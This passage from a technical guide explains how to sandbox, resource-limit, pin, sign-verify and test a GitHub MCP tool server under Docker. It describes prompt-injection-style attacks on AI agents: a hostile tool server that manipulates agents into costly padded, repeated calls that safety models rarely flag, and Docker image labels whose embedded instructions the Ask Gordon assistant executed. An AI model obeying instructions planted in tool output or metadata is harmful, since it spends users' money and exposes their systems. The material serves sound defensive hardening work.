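The gateway also has to limit the size of each reply. Since each message is one line, a hostile server that never ends its line could fill the gateway's memory. The server's memory limit does not prevent this because the gateway runs outside the container. The operator can set the gateway to reject any message larger than, say, 1 MB.

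### Docker's defaults and forty servers

The gateway limits each server to 1 CPU and 2 GB of memory by default, and the operator can change these limits. Docker lists no gateway options for limiting the number of processes, disk space or running time, or for setting a limit that several servers share.

Docker says the CPU limit reduces the impact of misuse. Its security notes describe a developer who hides a bitcoin miner in a server's image. The miner does not appear in the list of tools and runs during startup or while the server is idle. Docker says limits such as 0.5 CPU and 256 MB of memory would make it much less effective.

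On the example 16-core host, a server limited to 1 CPU can use 6.25% of the processor capacity, and one limited to 0.5 CPU can use about 3.1%. The miner would still run, and the user might take longer to notice it because the machine would stay responsive. The network rules would cut the miner off from the service that pays for its work. The operator could also spot it by its steady processor use, since the GitHub server should be idle between calls.

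The defaults apply to each server separately, so the limits of 40 servers can add up to 40 CPUs and 80 GB of memory on a machine with 16 cores and 64 GB. The kernel allows cgroup limits to exceed the machine's capacity in total. If all 40 servers are busy, each gets about 0.4 of a core and runs slowly. Running out of memory is more dangerous, because it can happen while every container is still below its own limit. The kernel then selects processes to kill from the whole machine.

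A shared parent cgroup fixes this. On most Linux systems, the operator can define one as a slice, a group of processes that the service manager systemd controls:

```ini
# /etc/systemd/system/tools.slice
[Slice]
CPUQuota=1200%
MemoryHigh=40G
MemoryMax=48G
MemorySwapMax=0
TasksMax=4096
```

Each tool container joins the slice through Docker's `--cgroup-parent tools.slice` option. Together, the tools can use at most 12 cores and 48 GB of memory, which leaves 4 cores and 16 GB for the rest of the system. Above 40 GB, the kernel slows them down before it kills anything. A cgroup cannot exceed its parent's limits, so a forty-first server has to share the same 48 GB. For containers that the gateway starts, the operator can set a default parent in Docker Engine's configuration, but that default applies to every container on the machine.

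If the tools together reach 48 GB, the OOM killer kills a process in one of the tool containers, possibly a well-behaved one. The operator therefore still needs a limit for each container to protect the tools from one another.

The slice does not limit how many containers exist. The kernel can cap the number of cgroups below a parent through `cgroup.max.descendants`, but a cap in the gateway is easier to work with because the gateway can return the reason for a refusal to the agent.

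### Setting a limit from measurements

The best published measurements of agent workloads are of coding agents. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on 111 software tasks with one language model and on 33 of those tasks with another. Each of the 144 runs had its own container with no resource limits, and the researchers recorded memory and CPU use every second.

The agent's own program used about 185 MB throughout. Test runs and package installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Memory use depended far more on the command than on the tool that ran it. A Git command added 13.5 MB on average, while 5% of test runs with one of the models added more than 518 MB. Processor use averaged 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with the other, so a host would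 run out of memory long before processor capacity.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a hard memory limit for the whole container always fits badly. They argue that if the operator sets it at average usage, the kernel kills the container during a spike, and if the operator sets it at the peak, over 90% of the memory goes to waste. But a cgroup limit is only a ceiling and does not set memory aside, so the waste occurs only if the operator or a scheduler reserves the full amount for every container.

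An operator can therefore set each limit above the peak and rely on the parent's limit to protect the host. If 40 tools each need 2 GB for 2% of the time, independently of one another, six or more will need it at the same moment only about 0.014% of the time. The independence assumption fails if a faulty update or an attack affects many tools at once, but the parent's limit still protects the host in that case.

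A hard memory limit that leaves no room for brief spikes can kill a container that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes this problem in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line. Each container got the memory specified for its task as both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit, and infrastructure errors affected as many as 6% of the tasks. The test's official leaderboard uses a sandbox that lets containers briefly exceed the specified memory, so Anthropic's scores did not match the leaderboard's.

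The GitHub server compiles nothing and runs no tests, so these figures are far too high for it. The operator can measure it directly:

1. Start the server with a generous limit, such as 2 GB, and without swap.
2. Let the agent use both tools for a long session, including several reads of the repository's longest issue.
3. Before the server stops, read `memory.peak`, `pids.peak` and `cpu.stat` in the container's cgroup folder. The kernel deletes these files together with the container.
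4. Repeat this in several sessions, take the highest peaks and add a margin.
5. Run the server with the new limits and check that it never reaches them.

On a host that uses systemd, the folder is normally `/sys/fs/cgroup/system.slice/docker-ID.scope`, where ID is the container's full identifier, as CubePath shows. For a container in the tools slice, `tools.slice` replaces `system.slice`. The kernel updates `memory.peak` continuously, so the file records spikes that a program checking once a second would miss. The figure includes cached files that the kernel could drop, so it may overstate how much memory the server needs.

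If the highest memory peak were 118 MB, for example, the operator could double it to 236 MB and round up to 256 MB. With a peak of 20 processes and threads, a limit of 64 would leave enough room. The start command then gets these options:

```bash
  --cgroup-parent tools.slice \
  --cpus 0.5 \
  --memory 256m --memory-swap 256m \
  --pids-limit 64 \
  --log-opt max-size=10m \
```

### Signs of a limit that is too low

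| Limit | What the operator notices | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Slow calls and timeouts, with no error from the kernel | `nr_throttled` in `cpu.stat` |
| Memory | Exit code 137, or a single failed call | `oom_kill` in `memory.events` |
| Processes | "Resource temporarily unavailable" | `max` in `pids.events` |
| Temporary folder | "No space left on device" | The space used in `/tmp` |

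Exit code 137 means that the container's main process was killed by signal 9, since Linux programs report such deaths as 128 plus the signal number. Both the OOM killer and `docker kill` use this signal, so the operator should check whether the `oom_kill` counter has risen. If Docker has already deleted the container, `docker events` can still show a recent out-of-memory event. The kernel may also kill a helper process instead of the main one, in which case the container keeps running and the agent receives only an error from the tool.

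To judge a CPU limit, the operator compares `nr_throttled`, the number of periods in which the container used up its quota, with `nr_periods`, the total number of periods. A server that ran out in 300 of 1,000 periods had to wait in 30% of them, which may be acceptable for a background job but annoying in a chat. `nr_throttled` excludes waiting caused by a parent's limit. If all the tools are slow and their own counters stay near zero, the operator should check `throttled_usec` in `cpu.stat.local`, which includes that time.

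Agents often retry failed calls. If the server runs out of memory on a long issue, each retry restarts the container, loads the same issue and fails at the same point, and the user pays for the model's work every time. But repeated calls alone do not prove that a limit is too low. Zheng and colleagues set no limits, yet they found at least three consecutive runs of the same test command in 28 of 33 tasks with one model and in 108 of 111 with the other. The longest series had 56 runs. Some processes also kept memory from one attempt to the next, up to 502 MB, so a limit that suits the first attempt may be too low for the fifth.

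A clear error message can break the cycle. The prototype in *AgentCgroup* puts each shell command into its own cgroup. When a command runs out of memory, it reports the command's peak memory use and suggests a smaller task, so the agent can change its approach. A gateway could do the same for the GitHub server by telling the agent to request 20 comments at a time.

The prototype also slows lower-priority work before killing it. Zheng and colleagues replayed three recorded workloads that together needed about 1,233 MB of memory on a machine that allowed them 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one workload without the prototype, but all three finished with it, and the most important one took 2.8% longer. The prototype needs a modified Linux kernel, and the researchers have not yet tested it with live agents.

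### Costs outside the container

A tool can run up a large bill without reaching any of the container's limits. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes agents that call a paid service in an endless loop and agents that an attacker persuades to request every record in a database. A server needs very little CPU time to send a heavy query because the database does the work. The catalogue calls these cases "denial of wallet", an attack that makes the victim pay for useless work. It recommends quotas for each user and session, strict timeouts, and monitoring for repetitive calls.

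In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hostile tool server can make an agent spend on its language model. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. The researchers changed only the text of otherwise harmless servers. The altered tool asked the agent to number its calls and include a long list of numbers in each one. If the agent shortened the list, the tool rejected it and asked for the full list again. The tool replied that the work was in progress until the agent had made a set number of calls, then returned the correct result.

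An automated search improved the wording by testing many small edits. The researchers then compared the altered servers with the originals on six language models, using 464 questions from two collections of tool-use tasks. With the altered servers, the models wrote between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per question on average. The largest increase was from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would raise the cost of a question from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents.

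The agents usually still gave the right answer, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. The share of questions on which the attack worked and the agent still answered correctly was 2 to 19 percentage points below the normal success rate, depending on the model and the question set. Two safety models that reviewed the full exchanges flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because nothing in them looked harmful. The experiments ran in a simulator with one tool per question, so the figures may differ for agents with many tools.

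The attack needed only about six calls per question, so a limit of 15 calls would not have affected it. Zhou and colleagues found that stricter limits on calls and tokens capped the cost but did not reliably stop the attack, which used up whatever the limits allowed. The GitHub server's operator can make the attack harder by having the gateway refuse any call to the issue-reading tool with more than, say, 100 characters of arguments, since that tool needs only an issue number. The user will already have paid for the first long list by the time the gateway refuses it, so the AI application also needs a limit on how much the model may write in one turn.

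Long tool results are expensive in a different way. Many agents send the entire conversation to the model again before each step, so the user pays for an old result every time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total number of input tokens over N model calls:

total = N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

P is the length of the initial prompt and T is the length of each tool result. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000 tokens, 20 calls use 230,000 input tokens and 40 calls use 860,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total. Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but the token count still grows at the same rate.

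In tests of malicious tools, the most expensive session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless session. Zhang and colleagues also report a 14,293-fold increase in tokens, but they compare the whole session with its first model call, which could be very short, so the dollar figures are a better guide to the harm.

They propose that the AI application check the length of the prompt, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls, and the total cost against set limits before it sends a tool result back to the model. They replayed 41 recorded attacks against three versions of these limits, and every version ended every attack. But under a fixed cost limit of 10 cents, only 13 of 24 long, legitimate tasks succeeded, compared with 22 when the application allowed more spending after verifying progress.

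Deleting old results is cheaper but can make the task fail. In tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases per provider when the application deleted those results, and in 10 or 11 when it replaced them with short summaries. The GitHub server's operator can therefore have the gateway return an issue's newest comments first and older ones only on request.

Zhang and colleagues found some form of these safeguards in 71 of 3,830 public repositories with MCP servers and related software. None had all four. The checks belong mainly in the AI application, so the count does not show how many applications have them.

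Outside services need protection from the agent too. GitHub normally allows a user 5,000 API requests an hour across all of that user's personal tokens. A GitHub tool server stuck in a loop can use up this allowance without coming near its CPU limit, blocking the user's other programs from the API until the hour ends. Every request passes through the proxy that adds the token, so the operator can set limits there, such as 300 requests an hour for reading issues and 5 for posting comments.

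## Pin container images and verify their signatures

The manifest, network rules and resource limits for the GitHub server are based on a program that the operator has examined and measured, but any replacement would get the same permissions. The start command identifies the image only as `github-issues`, which Docker treats as `github-issues:latest`, so the command does not guarantee which software runs.

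### Why a tag moves and a digest doesn't

A tag is a registry entry that links a readable name to a digest, and anyone with permission to publish in the repository can change it. Publishers move `latest` with every release, and many registries also let them overwrite a version tag such as `1.4.0`. An attacker who steals a publisher's password can also point a tag to a different image, and users will still see the name they expect.

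Nobody can move a digest this way, because it is a SHA-256 hash of the image's content. When Docker downloads an image by digest, it recalculates the hash and rejects content that doesn't match. An attacker would need to find different content with the same hash, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by trial and error.

Tags also cause confusion when no attacker is involved. If a machine already has a copy of a tagged image, `docker run` uses that copy, so two computers that start `github-issues:latest` on the same day may run different versions. Published instructions still commonly use the `latest` tag. GitHub uses `ghcr.io/github/github-mcp-server:latest` in a sample configuration for its own MCP gateway, although the gateway has accepted digests since version 0.2.17, according to GitHub's *Releases*.

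To pin the example server, the operator replaces the name at the end of the start command:

```bash
  ghcr.io/example/github-issues@sha256:DIGEST
```

`example` stands for the publisher's GitHub account and `DIGEST` for 64 hexadecimal characters. The server now stays the same until the operator changes this line. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so it only works well with a routine for updates.

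### Signing with a long-lived key

A digest fixes the content but doesn't show who published it. For that, a publisher can sign the digest, usually with Cosign, an open source tool from the Sigstore project. The simplest method uses a pair of keys:

1. The publisher creates a private key and a matching public key, keeps the private one secret and posts the public one where users can find it.
2. The publisher builds the image and uploads it to a registry, which fixes its digest.
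3. Cosign writes a short record that contains the digest and signs the record with the private key.
4. Cosign stores the signature in a registry, normally next to the image.

A verifier downloads the signature, checks it with the public key, and compares the digest in the signed record with the digest of the image it is about to start.

Signature verification depends on the publisher keeping its private key secret. A thief who copies the key can sign malicious images, with signatures indistinguishable from the publisher's, until every user stops accepting the matching public key. Users also need the correct public key, and an attacker who controls the page where the publisher posts it can substitute another.

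### Signing with Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Sigstore's "keyless" method replaces the long-lived key with the identity of the person or build job that signs. Suppose the publisher builds the GitHub server's image with GitHub Actions:

1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token, which names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another.
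2. Cosign creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. Cosign signs the digest and discards the private key.
5. Cosign records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

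The signing certificate will have expired long before most users verify the image, but the time in the log shows that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Publishers can also search the log for signatures in their name that they did not make.

Some older instructions use Docker Content Trust, a different signing system that Docker began retiring in July 2026 with short planned outages. Operators whose scripts use `docker trust` or set `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST` should move them to Cosign.

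### Digest, identity and issuer

Anyone can get a Fulcio certificate for their own account, so a valid keyless signature shows only that somebody signed the image. The verifier has to compare the digest, the signer's identity and the issuer with values the operator fixed in advance.

The signed digest must match the image that the host will start. Kong, which makes software for managing web APIs, has users look up a tag's digest and then verify that digest. If an operator instead verified the tag and then started the container by tag, someone could point the tag at a different image between the two steps.

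For an image signed in a GitHub Actions build, the signer's identity is the workflow file's URL followed by a branch or tag. The operator should get this identity from the publisher's repository or documentation, because copying it from the certificate of the image being verified would approve whoever signed it. If the image is signed with a long-lived key, the operator checks the signature against the public key instead of an identity.

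The issuer is the service that authenticated the signer's identity. Sigstore accepts several issuers, so a verifier that doesn't check the issuer will accept the publisher's name from any of them.

A loose identity pattern can undo much of this protection. The sample command for Dockyard, Stacklok's collection of repackaged MCP servers, accepts a signature from the right workflow on any branch. Someone who can create a branch in the repository could alter the workflow file on that branch and sign an image that passes verification. An exact identity is stricter, but the operator has to update it with each release.

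### Provenance levels and lists of components

Publishers can also sign statements about an image, which are called attestations. A provenance attestation records the source repository and commit, the build service and the digest of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for judging such records, has three build levels above zero:

| Level | What the build must provide | What it guards against |
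|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the image or its record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the provenance signing keys away from the build's own steps | Tampering by another build, or by code that runs during the build |

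The provenance cannot show that the service really isolates its builds, so the verifier has to decide which services it trusts at which level.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in an image and their versions. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the operator can search the SBOMs of all installed tools for that library. A signature on an SBOM shows who made the list, but the list can omit components, such as code that a developer copied into the project. Stacklok's *Verify the distribution* describes images that carry an SBOM, SLSA provenance and an OpenVEX document, in which the publisher assesses whether known flaws affect the product.

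### Verifying the GitHub server

The following script looks up the digest of version 1.4.0, verifies the signature and then verifies the provenance:

```bash
set -e
IMAGE=ghcr.io/example/github-issues
SIGNER=https://github.com/example/github-issues/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v1.4.0
ISSUER=https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com

DIGEST=$(docker buildx imagetools inspect "$IMAGE:1.4.0" \
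  --format '{{.Manifest.Digest}}')

cosign verify \
  --certificate-identity="$SIGNER" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer="$ISSUER" \
  "$IMAGE@$DIGEST"

cosign verify-attestation --type slsaprovenance1 \
  --certificate-identity="$SIGNER" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer="$ISSUER" \
  "$IMAGE@$DIGEST"

docker pull "$IMAGE@$DIGEST"
```

The first line stops the script at the first error, so the script doesn't download the image if a check fails. The second Cosign command also prints the provenance in encoded form. The operator should decode it and compare the repository and commit with the source they reviewed. They then put the digest into the start command and add `--pull never` so that Docker doesn't download anything when the server starts.

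A signature check can fail without an attack, for example because the publisher renamed the workflow file or moved the repository, which changes the signing identity. The operator should keep the old version running and confirm the change through the publisher's announcements before updating the expected identity.

### Where to enforce the check

The script protects the operator only if they remember to run it. A gateway can verify each image before starting the server, which suits a single machine such as the one in the running example. However, the gateway cannot control a server that a user starts by pasting a `docker run` command into an AI application's settings.

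Signature checks in the container runtime, the software that downloads and starts containers, cover more images than checks in the gateway. Podman and CRI-O read a policy file, `/etc/containers/policy.json`, which can require signatures for chosen registries. OKD, a community distribution of Kubernetes, lets an administrator write a policy for all or part of a cluster, then updates this file on every machine. Docker Engine does not use the file, so Docker users need the gateway or a script to verify signatures.

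Kubernetes can also reject a deployment at admission, when someone submits it. Mirantis' *Run only the images you trust* describes how the company's cluster software checks each deployment and stops it if the image is not trusted. An admission check should replace any tag with the digest it verified, because the machine that runs the container may download the image later. Admission does not cover containers that an administrator starts directly on one of the machines, but a runtime policy would still catch them.

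### Docker's signed catalog

Docker builds the images in the `mcp/` namespace on Docker Hub and signs them with a long-lived key. Docker (2025) keeps the signatures in a separate repository, `mcp/signatures`, and gives a Cosign command for checking them. With a local copy of the public key, the command looks like this:

```bash
COSIGN_REPOSITORY=mcp/signatures cosign verify \
  --key docker-mcp.pub \
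  mcp/aws-cdk-mcp-server@sha256:DIGEST
```

Docker's own version fetches the key from the main branch of a GitHub repository each time and names the image without a digest. Anyone who could change that branch could change which signatures pass, so a saved copy of the key is safer. Docker also builds each server from one specific Git commit and records it in an image label, `org.opencontainers.image.revision`, so a user can trace a signed image back to its source.

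Docker's key covers only images that Docker built. Docker's *MCP Toolkit FAQs* says the catalog also contains selected servers from the GitHub and HashiCorp registries. For these, Docker checks that the code builds, that the server starts and that it lists its tools, but these checks would not reveal a backdoor. Docker's newer catalog documentation, however, says that Docker builds and signs all local servers. The operator can check a particular server by looking up its image name with `docker mcp catalog server inspect`. If the name does not start with `mcp/`, the operator needs the publisher's own identity or key instead of Docker's.

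Docker's documents give different impressions of whether its gateway verifies image signatures by default. The security notes in the code repository announced that Docker Desktop 4.43 would activate verification. However, the command reference shows no default for `--verify-signatures` or `--block-network`, and the FAQ presents `--verify-signatures` as something the user adds.

Docker's *Releases* helps to reconcile them. Version 0.21.0, from September 2025, turned verification off by default for gateways that themselves run in a container. It must have been on in that setting before. The reading that fits all the evidence is that a gateway on the host never had it on by default, and that since version 0.21.0 a gateway in a container hasn't either. An operator should therefore treat verification as off and start the gateway with the option:

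```bash
docker mcp gateway run --verify-signatures
```

A server's name can lead to an image other than Docker's. Docker's *MCP Catalog Management* describes an older catalog system in which the gateway loads Docker's official catalog first, then catalogs the user has imported, then those in the `--catalog` option. If two catalogs contain the same server name, the gateway uses the entry from the catalog loaded last. A team can use this to pin its own version of a server. But an imported catalog from a stranger can also redefine a familiar name with a different start command, different host folders and an image that Docker never signed, even if Docker's key is still in place.

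Docker has deprecated this system for users of profiles, which are named selections of servers. A profile entry names its catalog explicitly, as in `catalog://mcp/docker-mcp-catalog/github`, so a second catalog cannot take over the server's name. But catalogs are now images too (Docker, 2026), and teams commonly share them by tag. Anyone who can move a catalog's tag can change its servers, so the operator should check the image digests again after each catalog update.

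### A malicious author

The fake Postmark server that copied users' email to its makers was postmark-mcp, a 2025 npm package with a one-line backdoor. A signature from its makers would have passed verification, and a vulnerability scanner would not have flagged the line because it contained no known flaw.

Someone has to read the changes in each new version. Pinning lets the operator review only the difference between the old and new commits. In a small server with two tools, a line that adds a recipient or a new web address stands out. But the server's libraries are usually much larger than its own code, and few operators will read them.

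Docker does part of this work for its catalog. Software checks for new commits every night and opens a pull request for each update, which Claude Code and OpenAI Codex then review for risky behaviour. Docker assumes that the code may contain instructions aimed at these reviewers, so it runs them in containers with read-only access to the code, no internet access and no credentials. A critical finding blocks the update, while a high or medium one only produces a warning. People still read the reports. As of December 2025 the reviewers had found logic errors with security consequences but nothing malicious, so it is unclear whether they would catch a deliberate backdoor.

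### A compromised build

Attackers can also take over an honest publisher's build process. On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) confirms that the malicious versions carried valid provenance.

The attacker had planted code in a cache that the release workflow loaded. The workflow had permission to request identity tokens, and the planted code found one in the machine's memory, much as in the tj-actions attack. It then used the token to publish directly to npm, skipping the step that checks whether a release should happen. The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch. A verifier that checked the digest, the identity and the issuer would have accepted every package.

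The malware then stole credentials and spread to other publishers' packages. Packages from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath also appeared to carry valid provenance, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026). According to the article, the malware forges an attestation for every package it republishes this way, whereas Sigstore issued the certificates for the TanStack packages to a real workflow.

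SLSA Level 3 is meant to prevent one build from interfering with another, for example by poisoning a shared cache. A policy that accepts only builders with real isolation would make this attack harder, but few users can judge a publisher's cache settings, so other defences matter more.

Waiting a week before adopting new versions would have worked well against this attack, which an outside researcher noticed within twenty minutes, as AppSec Santa (2026) reports. But a delay helps only if someone notices the problem in the meantime, and a backdoor like the one in postmark-mcp can go unnoticed for more than a week. Waiting also postpones security fixes, so the operator should make an exception when an update repairs a flaw that attackers can reach in the running server.

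Rebuilding from source is stronger but takes more work. The operator checks out the commit they reviewed, builds the image on their own machine with an empty cache, and signs it with their own key. They then no longer have to trust the publisher's build system. The build still downloads libraries, so it needs a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each one. If the GitHub server used a TanStack package, a build without a lock file during the attack could have put the malware into an image with a valid signature.

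### A vulnerable component

An honest publisher can sign an image that contains a flawed library. The signature stays valid after researchers discover the flaw because it covers the image's content, which has not changed. An image with a vulnerable version of mcp-remote, which let a malicious server run code on users' machines, would pass every check above.

The SBOM helps here. If the publisher has attached one with Docker's build tools, the operator can extract it with this command:

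```bash
docker buildx imagetools inspect "$IMAGE@$DIGEST" --format '{{json .SBOM}}'
```

A scanner such as Trivy can also examine the image directly and compare its components with a database of known flaws. The operator should repeat the scan regularly, for example weekly, because the database changes even when the image doesn't. For each match, the operator needs to know whether an attacker could reach the flawed code. A flaw in an image-processing library, for example, matters little to a server that handles only text.

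### Code that arrives after the check

A digest covers the files in the image but not what the program downloads later. Many guides start tool servers with `npx`, which downloads a JavaScript package and immediately runs it. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* warns that this means running a stranger's code with access to the user's system. Putting the command in a container does not fix the problem, because an image that starts with `npx some-server@latest` keeps the same digest even when the code it downloads changes.

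The malicious TanStack packages also relied on further code from GitHub, which npm fetched during installation because their package settings pointed to it. The reference was pinned to an exact commit hash, but the code was still malicious.

The publisher or operator should install all packages while building the image and start the finished program directly. Stacklok's Dockyard does this for servers that users would otherwise run with `npx`. The example server's network rules would block a download from npm. If a server fails at start-up for this reason, its image is incomplete.

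In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that MCP has a supply chain flaw because it starts local servers by running a command from the AI application's configuration. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users enter this command. Any operating system command they entered ran on the machine hosting the service. If it did not start a working MCP server, the user got an error message, but only after the command had run.

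OX traced the behaviour through a LangChain library to Anthropic's original MCP code. OX says it ran commands on six live services of real companies, made over 30 disclosures and obtained 10 entries for flaws rated high or critical.

Anthropic and LangChain both called the behaviour expected. Anthropic argued that it is not a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration file requires the user's explicit permission. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters that start local servers and to make developers responsible for securing code. OX replied that developers "are not security engineers" and that Anthropic could not expect tens of thousands of them to discover the danger one by one.

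Anthropic's argument holds on a laptop, where the person who edits the configuration can already run any command. It fails on a hosted service that accepts the configuration from strangers, and OX's six cases show that companies have built such services. A safer default in Anthropic's code might have prevented some of those cases, but a simple list of permitted programs would not be enough, because if the list included `npx`, an attacker could name a malicious package. The estimate of 200,000 servers at risk describes possible exposure, and attackers could not necessarily take over all of them.

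For the GitHub server, the operator should write the start command and prevent anyone else, including the agent, from changing it. GitHub's gateway goes further and rejects any local server whose command is not `docker`. This check helps only if the attacker cannot also choose the arguments, because `docker run` can give a container access to the host's entire file system.

### Instructions in image labels

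Image labels are short text, such as a description or version number, that the publisher attaches to an image. The digest covers them, so a signature proves that the publisher wrote them, but not that they are safe to act on.

In the attack that Noma Labs named DockerDash, an image label contained instructions for Ask Gordon, the AI assistant in Docker Desktop and Docker's command-line program. According to The Hacker News, when a user asks Gordon about the image, Gordon reads its labels and treats the instructions as a request, and the MCP Gateway runs the tools that Gordon calls. In cloud and command-line use, this let the attacker run commands with the user's Docker privileges. In Docker Desktop, Gordon had read-only permissions, but the attacker could still collect details of containers, mounted folders and the network.

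The attack worked without the user starting the image, so no setting on its container would have helped. Docker fixed the flaw in Docker Desktop 4.50.0 in November 2025, along with a similar one that attackers could exploit through repository descriptions on Docker Hub.

Image labels can also be a security risk when no language model reads them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker's MCP Gateway that let a label add arguments to the `docker run` command. A malicious image could use this to mount the host's file system and run its container as root. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50746*, the `no-new-privileges` setting didn't prevent this because the container had that access from the start.

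According to Docker (2026), the flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.2. Version 0.21.0 first let the gateway run images described only by their own labels, without a catalog entry. The gateway now takes only descriptive fields from a label and ignores any that control how the container runs.

An operator can read an unfamiliar image's labels with `docker image inspect`. If an AI assistant reads them instead, it should have no tools that can change anything or send data out. The limits on the GitHub server's container should come from the operator's own configuration, so that an image update can't loosen them.

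## Assemble the controls for one tool and test them

The operator can put the settings from the previous steps into a Docker Compose file, which describes several containers and the networks between them. This one defines the GitHub server and the proxy that adds its token, with the reason for each setting in a comment.

```yaml
services:
  github-issues:
    image: ghcr.io/example/github-issues@sha256:DIGEST  # the exact image the operator verified
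    pull_policy: never                # no download at start-up
    depends_on: [issues-egress]       # starts the proxy first
    user: "1000:1000"                 # an ordinary account, not root
    cap_drop: [ALL]                   # none of root's separate powers
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]   # no extra rights through other programs
    read_only: true                   # no changes to the server's own files
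    tmpfs: ["/tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=16m"]  # small scratch folder in memory
    networks: [issues-internal]       # only the proxy is within reach
    dns: 127.0.0.1                    # no answers for outside names
    environment:
      GITHUB_API_URL: http://issues-egress:8080  # sends API requests to the proxy
      GITHUB_REPOSITORY: OWNER/REPO   # the only repository it works with
    cgroup_parent: tools.slice        # shares one ceiling with all other tools
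    cpus: 0.5                         # half a core
    mem_limit: 256m                   # about twice the measured peak
    memswap_limit: 256m               # no swap
    pids_limit: 64                    # stops runaway process creation
    logging:
      driver: json-file
      options: {max-size: 10m}        # the log cannot fill the disk

  issues-egress:
    image: example/egress-proxy@sha256:DIGEST    # pinned like the server
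    user: "1001:1001"                 # a different account from the server's
    cap_drop: [ALL]                   # the proxy needs no special powers either
    read_only: true                   # nobody can rewrite its rules from inside
    mem_limit: 256m                   # a flood of requests cannot exhaust the host
    networks: [issues-internal, issues-external] # the only bridge to the internet
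    secrets: [github_app_key]         # fetches one-hour tokens; the server never sees it
    logging: {driver: journald}       # keeps the request log after the container is gone

networks:
  issues-internal:
    internal: true                    # no route to the internet
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4: isolated  # no route to the host
  issues-external: {}

secrets:
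  github_app_key:
    file: /etc/issues/github-app.pem  # readable only by the proxy's account
```

The last network option needs a recent version of Docker Engine. Without this option, Docker gives the host an address even on an internal network, and the container can connect to any service listening at that address.

The gateway starts the server with this command, in which `-T` turns off the terminal emulation that could garble the messages:

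```bash
docker compose -f /etc/issues/compose.yaml run --rm -T github-issues
```

Some rules belong in the proxy and the gateway instead of the Compose file:

| Component | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Accept only the four kinds of request for OWNER/REPO | A hostile server cannot use the rest of GitHub |
| Proxy | Replace any login header with a one-hour token for issues in that repository | Neither a stolen nor a smuggled token works |
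| Proxy | Allow 300 reads and 5 comments an hour | A loop cannot use up the GitHub allowance |
| Gateway | Offer two tools, and accept at most 100 characters of arguments for reading | Padded calls cost money |
| Gateway | End a call after 30 seconds and reject messages over 1 MB | A hung or flooding server cannot block the agent |
| Gateway | Block known token formats in comments and redact them in results | Catches accidental leaks |
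| Gateway | Show each comment to the user before posting | Only a person can spot private text in a valid comment |

An operator who uses GitHub's official tool server has more tools to remove. Stacklok's *GitHub MCP server guide* lists 46, including ones that delete files and merge pull requests. ToolHive's `--tools issue_read,add_issue_comment` option hides the other 44 from the agent, but doesn't limit what the server's own code can do. Another Stacklok page still uses `get_issue` in its example, but that tool isn't in the current list, so ToolHive may reject a command copied from there.

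Stacklok's *thv run* lists "warn" as ToolHive's default for image verification, so the operator has to add `--image-verification enabled`. The `thv run` command has no option for CPU or memory limits, and `--secret` puts the token in an environment variable inside the container.

### Test each control

Anthropic rates a container's isolation as "setup dependent", and a setting may not do what its name suggests. The Amazon sandbox that let DNS lookups out was set to "no network access", according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026).

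The GitHub server's image may contain no shell or network tools. The operator can swap in an image that does and leave every other setting alone, using a second Compose file:

```yaml
services:
  github-issues:
    image: test-tools      # an image with curl, dig, ping and Python
    entrypoint: ["sh"]
```

```bash
docker compose -f compose.yaml -f test.yaml run --rm github-issues
```

The operator runs the commands below in that shell unless the table names another place.

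| Control | Test | Expected result | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted host | `curl -m 5 https://example.com`, then `curl -m 5 https://1.1.1.1` | Both fail | A web page or a redirect |
| Unlisted DNS name | Look up a random name under a domain whose DNS server the operator runs | An error, and no entry in that server's log | The name in the log, even if the lookup returned an error |
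| UDP | `dig @1.1.1.1 example.com` | "Network unreachable" or a timeout | An IP address |
| ICMP | `ping -c 1 1.1.1.1` | "Network unreachable" or no reply | A reply with a time in milliseconds |
| Metadata address | `curl -m 5 http://169.254.169.254/` on the cloud machine | No connection | Any HTTP response, even error 401 |
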